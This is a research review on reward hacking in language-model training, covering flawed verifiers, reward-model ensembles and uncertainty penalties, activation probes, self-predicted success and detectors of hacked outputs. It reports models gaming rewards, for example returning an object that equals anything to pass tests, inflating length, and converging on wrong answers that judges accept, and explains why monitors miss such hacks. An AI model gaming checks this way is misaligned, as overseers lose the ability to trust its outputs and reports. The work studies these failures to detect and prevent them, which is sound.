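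No person supplied new labels in this experiment. One language model revised the scoring system, another applied it, and three more judged the final outputs. If these models share a blind spot, the policy could exploit it without lowering the reported results. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly warns that the policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other and settle into a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

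### When a program checks the answer

Many developers now train reasoning models with automatic checks of mathematics or code. These checks require no new human labels, and developers can apply them to every output at every step. A fixed checker doesn't lose accuracy on a given answer as the policy changes, but the share of the policy's answers that it gets wrong can change.

The remaining boundary is where the checker itself stops being reliable. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that failing a test is good evidence that a solution is wrong, but passing shows only that none of the tested failures occurred. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) therefore overstates the reliability of code checkers when it describes checkers as exact in mathematics and code and as proxies nearly everywhere else.

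A checker that accepts wrong answers is more dangerous than one that rejects right ones, because training makes accepted answers more common. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports that, in experiments with deliberately flawed checkers, damage grew 2.3 times as steeply with the checker's errors when it was too lenient as when it was too strict. Hong and colleagues used a strict checker. On a standard set of test answers, it rejected 37% of the right ones, but only 4% of those it accepted were wrong, which may be why it worked well as a reward.

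That 4% came from ordinary answers, and optimization could raise it. The developer may not notice, because a wrong answer that passes looks the same as a right one in the training record. If 90% of outputs pass, a third of those could be wrong without changing the record. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the information available during such training is generally not enough to detect these errors. They propose auditing some outputs for actual correctness and using the results to correct the training. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and increased the share of right answers. So developers with an automatic checker still need some fresh measurements of the true objective.

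### The limits of fresh measurement

Human labels are slow to collect. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the number of labels needed to train a 9-billion-parameter model. They updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, and collected labels for the pairs of outputs on which an ensemble disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the policy matched one trained with a fixed reward model on 200,000. Updating both models without choosing pairs this way also did much better than using a fixed reward model.

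The raters in this experiment were simulated, so their answers were immediate. With real raters, collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 would mean stopping for new labels about 310 times. At one hour per batch, the labeling alone would take 13 days. Fresh labels also don't guarantee stable training. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed, and that they had to change the policy's training rule to prevent this.

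Human judges are also reliable only within limits. Asghari and colleagues expect models' outputs to become too complex for people to compare as the models improve. They suggest having AI help, for example by giving reasons that a person can check. If raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, collecting more of their labels will only train the reward model to match that preference more accurately.

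A refreshed reward may also be reliable only for about as much optimization as developers used while correcting it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes training new policies on a corrected reward for more steps than the correction used. The longer training helped in a simulation of pandemic policy, but much longer training made the policy worse in a simulation of glucose control. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as the correction used.

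SafeOpt deals with this problem by certifying each new step before taking it, but its assumptions have no known equivalent for open-ended text. A slope limit requires a measure of distance under which similar outputs have similar values, yet adding "not" to a medical instruction barely changes the text and can make it deadly. The dial in the example has one dimension, while a long answer involves thousands of choices, which allow far too many possible answers for an algorithm to certify one by one.

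A developer could instead apply SafeOpt to a single training setting, such as the KL budget, and require the average gold score to stay above a threshold. SafeOpt would still need a limit on how steeply the score can fall. In the coding experiment described earlier, measurements from before the peak would have been little help in predicting how steeply the gold results later fell. The average could also stay above the threshold while the model fails on one kind of task.

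## Does uncertainty rise where an optimizer finds errors?

Every uncertainty penalty relies on the model being less certain about the outputs it overrates than about those it scores correctly. Where this assumption fails, the penalty lowers scores that were already correct, and the optimizer keeps exploiting the errors. Whether the assumption holds for an ensemble depends on how much of their error the members share.

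### Shared and individual errors

Suppose each of J models scores an output at its true value, plus an error c that all the models share, plus an independent error u of its own. Let disagreement be the average squared distance between the models' scores and their mean. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

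expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

Adding models shrinks the individual part of the error but leaves the shared part unchanged. The shared part does not appear in the formula for disagreement.

If five models' shared and individual errors each have a standard deviation of 1, a single model's total error has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Averaging the five scores reduces this to √1.2, or about 1.1, and adding more models cannot bring it below 1. The expected disagreement is 0.8, and would still be 0.8 if the shared error were ten times as large.

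If this ensemble is used for best-of-1,000, with true values that follow a standard normal distribution as in the earlier Gaussian example, the winner's mean score is about 4.8, but its true value is only 2.2. Of the 2.6 points of error, 2.2 are shared and 0.4 come from individual errors. If all the errors are also normally distributed, the models disagree about this winner no more, on average, than about a random output, because the mean of a set of normal draws is independent of their spread. A variance penalty would therefore give no protection. Disagreement can indicate shared errors only if the models' individual errors are larger on some outputs than on others, and the shared errors tend to be large on those same outputs.

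Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from an ensemble's scores alone can reveal an error that all its models share. If five models all give an answer a 7, the answer may be worth 7, or it may be worth 4 and all five overrate it by 3. The developer therefore needs an outside measure, such as human judgments. But random mistakes in that measure look exactly like a shared error, because the developer compares every model with the same wrong value. With two outside measures whose mistakes are unrelated, the developer can separate the measures' mistakes from the ensemble's shared error.

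### Twenty-five reward models

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found that an ensemble's uncertainty correlated only weakly with its errors. They had fine-tuned all the members from one language model and suspected that this made the members too similar. They suggested training several language models instead.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) did so in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model with five further seeds, producing 25 reward models for each combination of task and model size. The three sizes ranged from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and the three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries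 consistent with their source.

The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the largest size, their average accuracy on Reddit summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But their scores diverged when the researchers used one of them to pick the best of 64 summaries. The reward model used for picking gave the chosen summaries an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Reward models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning gave the chosen summaries 2.63, and those with different pretraining gave them 2.35. So changing only the fine-tuning exposed less than half as much overrating as changing the pretraining.

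Disagreement between the reward models, a measure of uncertainty, also grew during reinforcement learning. The researchers regularly sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and had the reward models rank them. The rankings became less alike as training went on, especially when the KL penalty was weak or the reward models had different pretraining.

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models and used them to choose the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary above the unoptimized policy's summary on 85.3% of prompts when a single reward model made the choice, 87.3% when an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning did, and 90.0% when the members differed in pretraining.

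The gap was much larger under strong reinforcement learning. The table shows the larger reward model's score for assistants trained against the smallest reward models. A lower KL coefficient allows more optimization.

| KL coefficient | Single reward model | Same pretraining, mean | Different pretraining, mean | Different pretraining, mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
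| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

At a coefficient of 0.1, pretraining made almost no difference to the mean rule. At 0.025, only the ensembles with different pretraining scored well above zero, and they scored lower than at 0.05.

The results in the last column weaken the case for uncertainty penalties. Subtracting the standard deviation never helped the more diverse ensemble here, and at the lowest coefficient it halved the score. It did raise the less diverse ensemble's score from 0.04 to 0.24. In best-of-64, the penalized rule and the plain mean were nearly equal, at 89.5% and 90.0%. Averaging removes individual members' errors even if their disagreement doesn't show where those errors are, so the success of these ensembles is weak evidence that disagreement marks the errors.

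The larger reward model may also have scored responses too highly, because it was trained on the same preference data. Evaluation with a separate language model, PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, showed more reward hacking.

### The hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five kinds of reward hacking that the ensembles failed to prevent, even when the members differed in pretraining. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning, about half of the answers did. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original post. In the news task, where the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because summaries with fewer claims contain fewer possible errors. Policies trained against individual members drifted in the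 same directions.

Their explanation is that ensemble members tend to disagree on borderline cases near their training data, but may all extrapolate in the same way far from it. If preferred summaries are slightly longer than rejected ones, every member can learn that longer is better, and the training data contains no summary long enough to show where this stops being true.

Even if reward models disagree more as their error grows, penalizing disagreement may not stop an optimizer from exploiting the error. Suppose five reward models add an average of one point for every ten extra words, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points between models. At 200 extra words, the mean bonus is 20 points and the standard deviation is 2. Subtracting the standard deviation still leaves a bonus of 18 points, and the penalized score keeps rising with length. Subtracting half the variance stops the growth,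 but only at 1,000 extra words. The penalty has to start growing faster than the false reward before the answer becomes bad.

### What more models can achieve

A theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues treats each reward model in an ensemble as an independent draw from all the models that a training procedure could produce. The average score that those possible models would give is r̄. When a policy optimizes the mean of n drawn models under a KL penalty, its gold reward approaches that of the policy that optimizes r̄ as n grows, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

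A larger ensemble therefore leads toward the policy that r̄ favors. That is the ideal policy if r̄ equals the gold reward, but if r̄ is biased, using four times as many models halves the distance to the wrong policy. A variance penalty would change the target policy only where the possible models disagree.

The guarantee is also much weaker under strong optimization pressure. It includes a constant that, for scores between −1 and 1, can be as large as exp(2/λ)/λ, where λ is the strength of the KL penalty. This maximum is 7.4 at λ = 1 and about 5 billion at λ = 0.1. The paper did not test ensembles experimentally.

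Combining models from different organizations may not remove the shared bias. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B on grade-school math problems without showing it the answers. Four judges, the policy itself and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, each gave a probability that the answer was correct, and the reward was the average logarithm of these probabilities. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned formulaic reasoning that most of the judges accepted. This reward was already more pessimistic than a plain average of the probabilities, because averaging logarithms gives extra weight to a judge with a very low probability.

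Outside information worked better than extra judges. In a run where the policy was the only judge of its own answers, Rentschler and Roberts included the correct answer in 1% of the judging prompts. This largely prevented the collapse, with only a slight loss of accuracy.

Agreement among samples is an even worse guide to correctness when it is the reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that earned reward when its answer matched the majority of its own sampled answers. It learned to answer 0 to different science problems, even when its written reasoning had reached the right answer, so the samples agreed completely but were all wrong.

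### When disagreement falls as the error grows

Disagreement can also start high and then disappear. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied Dreamer, which trains a robot controller inside a learned model of its environment. The model compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change.

The researchers started the model from unusual states in four simulated tasks, had it predict 50 steps ahead, and ran the same actions in the real simulator. Disagreement among an ensemble of five predictors was high at first but soon fell to its normal level, while the gap between the predicted and actual body positions kept growing. The predicted rewards were also too high.

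Berger and colleagues' explanation is that the predictions drift toward states that were common in training. The predictors agree about what follows from a familiar state, even when the real robot would not be in that state. Their disagreement therefore reflects uncertainty about the next step, but not the errors that have already accumulated. On one task, a model that predicted physical quantities directly instead became unstable and showed high uncertainty. The penalties of MOPO and MOReL, described earlier, rely on models of that kind, so their success may not carry over to models that work from images.

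### A claim that pessimism backfires

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that cautious training on fixed data leads to more reward hacking later. They use "pessimism" to mean a strong KL constraint (β) rather than an uncertainty penalty, but their explanation depends on ensemble disagreement.

They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on general preference data, with β set to 0.31, 1.00 or 2.38. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. They then trained each policy further by reinforcement learning on grade-school math problems, using the mean score of three small reward models as a proxy for accuracy, the true objective. To measure the damage, they divided the proxy score and the accuracy by their starting values and added up how far the proxy score exceeded the accuracy during training. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8, from the lowest β to the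 highest.

They propose that a strong constraint leaves the policy with a narrow range of answers, that the reward models disagree about these answers, and that the optimizer exploits the disagreement. Average disagreement did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09.

The paper reports a perfect rank correlation between β and damage, with a p-value below 0.05. But three values can be ordered in only six ways, so a measure unrelated to β would match its order one time in six. With five settings, the chance would be one in 120. The paper also used β to set the KL penalty during the later reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of cautious early training from the effect of the later penalty.

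Other results fit the mechanism poorly. The entropy of the policies' outputs, a measure of their variety, was almost the same at every β (0.81 to 0.82). The appendix proves that entropy cannot fall as β rises, which is the opposite of the main text's claim.

The measure of damage is also doubtful. For most of the training, accuracy improved more than the proxy score, each relative to its starting value, and at the lowest β the difference reached about three million. A number that large probably comes from dividing by a starting accuracy of zero plus a tiny constant. If so, the three totals may not be comparable.

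The experiment is therefore a reason to test the effect of β properly, but weak evidence that caution backfires. Even if the result holds up, it does not count against uncertainty penalties, because Sahoo and colleagues optimized the mean score without one. Disagreement also rose with the damage, which an uncertainty penalty needs in order to work.

### Where uncertainty penalties succeed

Coste and colleagues had the clearest success in language models, even though their five reward models shared the same pretraining. The gold model that judged their results also supplied the labels, so the only wrong labels were those they flipped at random. Random flips don't favor any particular kind of answer, so the reward models' errors came mainly from limited data, noise and the models' small size. Singha also reports almost no safety violations with an uncertainty penalty when the added label noise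 was random.

Biased labels are different because every model in an ensemble trained on them learns the same bias. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) gives an example with models that estimate how likely a partial solution is to reach a correct answer. These estimates depend on which model finishes the solution. When a weaker model took over, the estimates were too high on average, and the bias was larger on unfamiliar problems. More labels of the same kind would reduce the ordinary prediction error but not this bias.

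Missing data can also produce shared errors. The assistant data showed no preference for lists, yet several reward models came to favor them. Members that differ in pretraining are less likely to make the same error where data is missing, but the number of models can overstate how much independent information they add. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four judges provided only about as much information as 1.5 independent ones. This may be an underestimate, since they measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes would count as shared error. In a separate test with five judges and 120 math problems, penalizing disagreement gave a correct choice on just one more problem than using the plain mean.

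The optimizer's strength also matters. In reinforcement learning, Coste and colleagues' penalties needed a KL penalty alongside them, and Rentschler and Roberts's judges became misleading only late in training. A penalty that works under mild selection may therefore fail when the developer trains for longer.

Eisenstein and colleagues recommend measuring distance from the training data directly, which doesn't require the reward models to disagree. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes a related method that penalizes answers whose internal features are far from those of the starting policy's answers. The penalty is larger for shifts in directions in which those answers rarely vary. Like Yu, Wu and Block's caution method, such a penalty can catch a hack that every reward model scores highly.

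To test whether uncertainty rises where an optimizer finds errors, a developer has to collect outputs at several levels of optimization, have people judge them, and check whether uncertainty is higher for the outputs the reward model overrated than for the rest. Better uncertainty estimates on ordinary data would not answer this question. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty but leaves out policy optimization to study the estimates in isolation.

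## Can the boundary be read from inside the model?

An ensemble's disagreement can't reveal an error that all its members share. A single model may already hold information about its own limits, which a developer could extract before relying on its output. The developer can ask the model how likely it is to succeed, or use a probe to check for signs of failure in its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. The developer can also measure how far an output lies from familiar ones in the model's internal space, which doesn't require any examples of failure.

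### Asking the model

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced a measure called P(IK), for "probability that I know", and showed that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. Researchers have recently asked models to make similar predictions about coding and other practical tasks.

Such predictions can be overconfident, and they can fail to separate the tasks a model will solve from those it won't. Suppose a model solves half of a set of tasks. If it predicts a 90% chance of success on every task, it is overconfident by 40 points and its predictions don't separate the tasks at all (an AUROC of 0.5). If it predicts 95% for the tasks it will solve and 85% for the others, it is just as overconfident but separates them perfectly. A developer with some labeled examples can correct the second set of predictions by lowering them or moving a threshold, but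 neither change would make the first set separate the tasks.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. All the models were overconfident, but most predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

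The same researchers then offered the models 512 sequences of nine contracts. A model earned $1 for solving a task, lost $1 for failing, and earned nothing for declining. It could see the results of its earlier contracts. The researchers chose the tasks so that a model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. On average, a model would therefore earn nothing by accepting every contract and 50 cents per contract offered by accepting only those it could solve.

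Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose even though its AUROC did not improve. A model that accepts half of the offers and succeeds on 60% of them earns an average of 10 cents per offer, so a modest ability to tell which tasks it can complete is profitable once the model is selective enough. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident and made almost no profit. The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities of success they stated, but those probabilities were too high.

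In a third experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to update their predictions after every command they ran while repairing software. Only four separated successes from failures significantly better at the end than after the first command. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so their AUROC improved at first and later fell below its starting value.

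*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 100 software tasks. For each task, one copy of the model estimated the chance of success before the attempt, and another reviewed the finished code and made its own estimate.

| Model | Actual success | Success predicted after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
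| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code did not improve the predictions. AUROCs were slightly lower afterwards, but with only 100 tasks, the difference could be chance. Doubts during the work were no more informative. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of its attempts, but by similar amounts in successes and failures.

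Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made its estimates less overconfident. For GPT, the estimates fell by about the same amount for working and broken code, so recalibrating the original estimates would have worked better. For Gemini and Claude, they fell further for broken code, but the difference was not statistically significant. Asking several models would not have helped much either. Before the attempts, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

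*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), which tested models on command-line work, also found slightly more overconfidence on harder tasks. On the easier of two benchmarks, predicted success exceeded actual success by 13 percentage points for the large model GLM-5.2, 22 for the small Tmax-9B and 38 for the small Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder benchmark, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. The models lowered their predictions on the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

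None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, which may predict their success better.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can train a model to state better probabilities. In Hathidara's *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B states a confidence c at every step of a task. The reward for that confidence depends on whether the whole attempt eventually succeeds (Y = 1) or fails (Y = 0):

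reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

which is highest when c = p. With a true chance of 30%, stating 30% earns 0.79 on average, while stating 90% earns 0.43.

Hathidara trained the agent on recordings of its earlier attempts in three simulated environments. The table shows how well the agent's confidence then predicted the outcomes of other recordings.

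| Environment | AUROC before training | AUROC after training | AUROC from step number and output length alone | AUROC after training, with their effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

In two of the three environments, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output predicted the outcome better than the trained confidence did. Attempts that have already taken many steps may be more likely to fail, so a model's confidence can seem to predict failure when it only reflects how long the attempt has run. After Hathidara removed this effect, the trained confidence kept some predictive power, while the untrained agent's confidence fell to about chance.

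Before training, uncertainty in the agent's choice of tokens predicted failure better than its stated confidence did. After training, token uncertainty predicted failure worse than guessing in TextWorld and WebShop, because the agent had become most certain of its tokens during failed attempts.

The recordings contained only one attempt per task, so they could not show whether the agent was recognizing hard tasks or bad attempts. Hathidara therefore also trained agents on live attempts in ALFWorld, several per task. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From their first step, the trained agents could tell which tasks they were likely to fail. They had more trouble telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task.

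### Fitting a probe to the activations

A probe doesn't rely on what the model states. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) fitted one to Qwen3-4B, using 444 programming problems:

1. Run the problem through the model and record the activations at the last token, before the model writes any code. Each layer gives 2,560 numbers.
2. Let the model write a solution, run the tests, and label the activations "pass" or "fail".
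3. Put the numbers on a common scale and compress them into a shorter list, h, that keeps 95% of their variation.
4. On four-fifths of the problems, find weights w and a constant b that make 1/(1 + exp(−(w·h + b))) high for passes and low for fails. This value is the predicted probability of a pass.
5. Test the probe on the remaining problems, and repeat the process with 50 random splits.

The language model itself never changes. The probe's average AUROC was 0.881, so it could usually predict, before the model wrote any tokens, which problems the model would solve.

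Such a probe might mostly be detecting prompt length, since longer problems tend to be harder and length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. To test this, Di Cicco fitted a straight line predicting each of the 2,560 numbers from prompt length, subtracted the prediction, and fitted the probe again. The AUROC fell only to 0.842. But other things also make a problem hard, and Di Cicco did not remove the effect of the problems' easy, medium and hard labels, which might account for much of the remaining signal.

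A probe can also be very accurate on the task it was trained for but useless for a closely related one. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one, such as 17 for 12 × 5. Probes trained to recognize these altered problems had AUROCs above 0.98.

The same probes were close to chance at predicting which altered problems would end in a wrong answer. A probe that gives nearly every altered problem a high score can't separate the ones where the model recovers from the ones where it doesn't. A probe trained on final answers might have done better, so the activations may still contain information about the final answer.

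The models' stated confidence was nearly always at one of two extreme values, and answers with high and low confidence were wrong about equally often. The activations contained a clear sign of the altered step that the stated confidence did not reflect.

Goel and colleagues also used the probe to trigger repairs. Asking the model to recheck its work, or redoing the previous step, spoiled right answers about as often as it corrected wrong ones. Generating several versions of the next step and keeping the one with the lowest probe score worked better. On Llama-3.1-8B, this corrected four wrong answers and spoiled none, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

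### What survives a new language or benchmark

Di Cicco's probe was tested on new problems of the same kind as its training problems. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, tested probes in less familiar conditions. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote up to ten programs for each problem, then judged each program with a "yes" or "no". The researchers tried to predict both whether the program was correct and whether the model's verdict on it was correct. These can differ, since a model that rejects a broken program has given a correct verdict on an incorrect one.

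The researchers compared several signals. The simplest was output confidence, based on the probability the model gave to its one-word answer. Another was an ordinary probe. A third, the causal probe, used only a small part of the activations, summarized in six numbers. To find that part, they copied pieces of the activations from one judging run into another and looked for a piece that made the second run produce the first run's verdict. They hoped that a signal that controls the verdict would carry over to new conditions better than one that only correlates with it.

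The table shows AUROCs for probes tested in the programming language they were trained on and in a different one (Python, C++ or Java). The test problems were new in both cases.

| Model and signal | Program correct, same language | Program correct, new language | Verdict correct, same language | Verdict correct, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, output confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.644 | 0.643 |
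| Qwen3-Coder, ordinary probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.761 | 0.668 |
| Qwen3-Coder, causal probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.758 | 0.728 |
| gpt-oss, output confidence | 0.696 | 0.691 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| gpt-oss, ordinary probe | 0.859 | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| gpt-oss, causal probe | 0.846 | 0.666 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

Output confidence hardly changed with the language. The probes did much better than output confidence in the language they were trained on, but when predicting whether a program was correct, they lost most or all of that advantage in a new language. For gpt-oss, the ordinary probe's lead over output confidence fell from 0.163 to 0.002.

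The causal probe carried over best for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, but not for gpt-oss's. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the six-number piece almost always changed the verdict, but that piece was no better than a random piece of the same size at predicting whether the verdict was right. So finding what controls a model's decision doesn't necessarily show when the decision is correct.

Changing the benchmark had a larger effect on verdicts. For Qwen3-Coder, the ordinary probe's AUROC fell from 0.699 on the competition problems it was trained on to 0.480, no better than guessing, on practical tasks that use software libraries. The causal probe did equally badly. When trained on the practical tasks and tested on the competition problems, the causal probe reached 0.695, slightly above output confidence (0.669), while the ordinary probe stayed near chance (0.516). Predictions of whether a program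 was correct transferred better. The ordinary probe reached 0.656 on the practical tasks, compared with 0.688 for a probe trained on them directly. But output confidence reached 0.650 without any training, so the transferred probe added almost nothing.

### Recognizing hard problems is different from ranking answers

These AUROCs mix the ability to tell easy problems from hard ones with the ability to tell working programs from broken ones for the same problem. Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of two problems, and nine work for the easy problem but only one works for the hard problem. A score that gives every program for the easy problem a 1 and every program for the hard problem a 0 has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 programs, even though it doesn't depend on the code. Among programs for the same problem, its AUROC is 0.5.

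Campos and colleagues found that much of the probes' success was of this kind. In a new programming language, the signals had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.81 for program correctness across all programs, but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs for the same problem. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem had an AUROC of 0.891 in the language it was trained on, slightly higher than the 0.886 for a probe also given the code. Among programs for the same problem, their AUROCs were 0.514 and 0.553, respectively.

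Gpt-oss was a partial exception. The trained signals ranked its programs for the same problem with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.78 in their training language, but lost most of that ability in a new language.

Di Cicco's probe could show only the first ability, because its input included no code and each problem had only one attempt. Hathidara's agents also learned more about tasks than about attempts.

Best-of-n and GRPO both compare answers to the same prompt, so an uncertainty penalty that depends only on the prompt has no effect on either. A developer can still use a probe that detects hard problems to decide which prompts to send to a person or a stronger model, but the probe can't stop an optimizer from picking a bad answer to a given prompt.

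Models can sometimes compare finished attempts better when they have more evidence. Suvarna and colleagues had models read the records of 32 command-line attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each task, including error messages and test output, and choose one attempt. Random choice gave a 42.0% success rate, Qwen3.5-9B's own choices gave 54.2%, and GLM-5.2's gave 64.6%. A perfect judge would have reached 85.0%. Both models did substantially better than random choice but still missed many successful attempts.

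### Measuring distance from familiar answers

A distance measure might catch a kind of failure that nobody has labeled, because it needs only ordinary outputs, while a probe needs examples of failure.

The distance penalty in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, mentioned earlier, relies on a reward model called InfoRM, which first compresses each answer into a set of internal features. Its training encourages these features to keep what predicts people's preferences and discard the rest. The paper also uses the distance to test whether an answer is unusual:

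1. Collect answers from the policy before reinforcement learning, and calculate the mean μ and covariance Σ of their features. The covariance describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
2. For a new answer with features s, calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance, D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
3. Find the probability that an ordinary answer would be at least this far from the mean. If the ordinary features follow a bell curve, D² follows a known distribution, the chi-squared distribution.
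4. Flag the answer if this probability is below a threshold such as 1%, and track the share of flagged answers during training.

The distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An answer that differs from the mean by 0.5 on the first feature alone has a D² of 0.25, and 88% of ordinary answers are at least that far away. The same difference on the second feature alone gives a D² of 25, which only about one ordinary answer in 270,000 would reach.

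The researchers trained four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and checked the answers on 15 datasets. Reward-hacked answers were consistently far from ordinary ones, while other answers from the trained policies stayed close. The share of flagged answers was low early in training and rose sharply later, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop.

However, the result depends on InfoRM's features. In an ordinary reward model's internal space, unusual answers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacking. Even in InfoRM's space, simpler distances that ignore how much each feature varies did not clearly separate the two groups. A developer therefore can't apply this test to just any existing reward model.

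The labels also make the test easier than it might be in practice. GPT-4 labeled answers as hacked using a list of known, conspicuous symptoms such as excessive caution, irrelevant replies and repetition. Both GPT-4 and the distance test could miss an answer that is wrong in substance but resembles a typical good answer.

### Detecting reward hacking as it happens

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, by Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), describes a detector for reward hacking. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of each of three language models, one on examples of reward hacking and one on ordinary instructions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations so that only a few features are active at a time, and trained classifiers to tell the two versions apart. The detector averages the classifiers' scores over the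 tokens and layers of an answer.

They then tested the detector on new versions fine-tuned on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples, using GPT-4o to judge which answers were hacked. Across these mixtures and the version trained only on hacking, the detector's F1 score ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that were hacked with the share of hacked answers that were flagged. The results suggest that the detector also works on partly hacked versions of a model that it wasn't trained on.

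But a poor detector can have a high F1 when hacking is common. If 80% of answers are hacked, flagging every answer gives an F1 of 0.89. The classifiers also learned which version of the model produced the activations, so they may partly detect the effects of fine-tuning rather than hacking in a particular answer.

The timing of the signal varied between models. When the models reasoned before answering, Llama's score peaked near the start, while Qwen's rose toward the end. Wilhelm and colleagues propose this kind of monitoring as an early warning, but checking only the first few tokens would work better for Llama than for Qwen.

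These models learned to hack by imitating examples. In the coding experiment from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, described earlier, a model discovered hacks through reinforcement learning against flawed tests. One hack was to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison in the tests succeeds.

The researchers looked for warning signs before hacking became common. At regular intervals, they showed the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what weakness in the tests it might exploit. Two other language models scored the replies. The model could judge correctness from around step 27, predict whether the tests would accept a solution from around step 47, and explain exploits from around step 103. Sustained hacking, meaning that at least 25% of solutions were hacks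 at two checks in a row, began around step 164.

A combined score for the three abilities crossed 0.35 about 40 steps before sustained hacking began. Even among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of solutions were hacks, those with a high score had an average hacking rate of 37% 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with a low score. The researchers chose the 0.35 threshold after seeing the results, so another training run might give a shorter warning.

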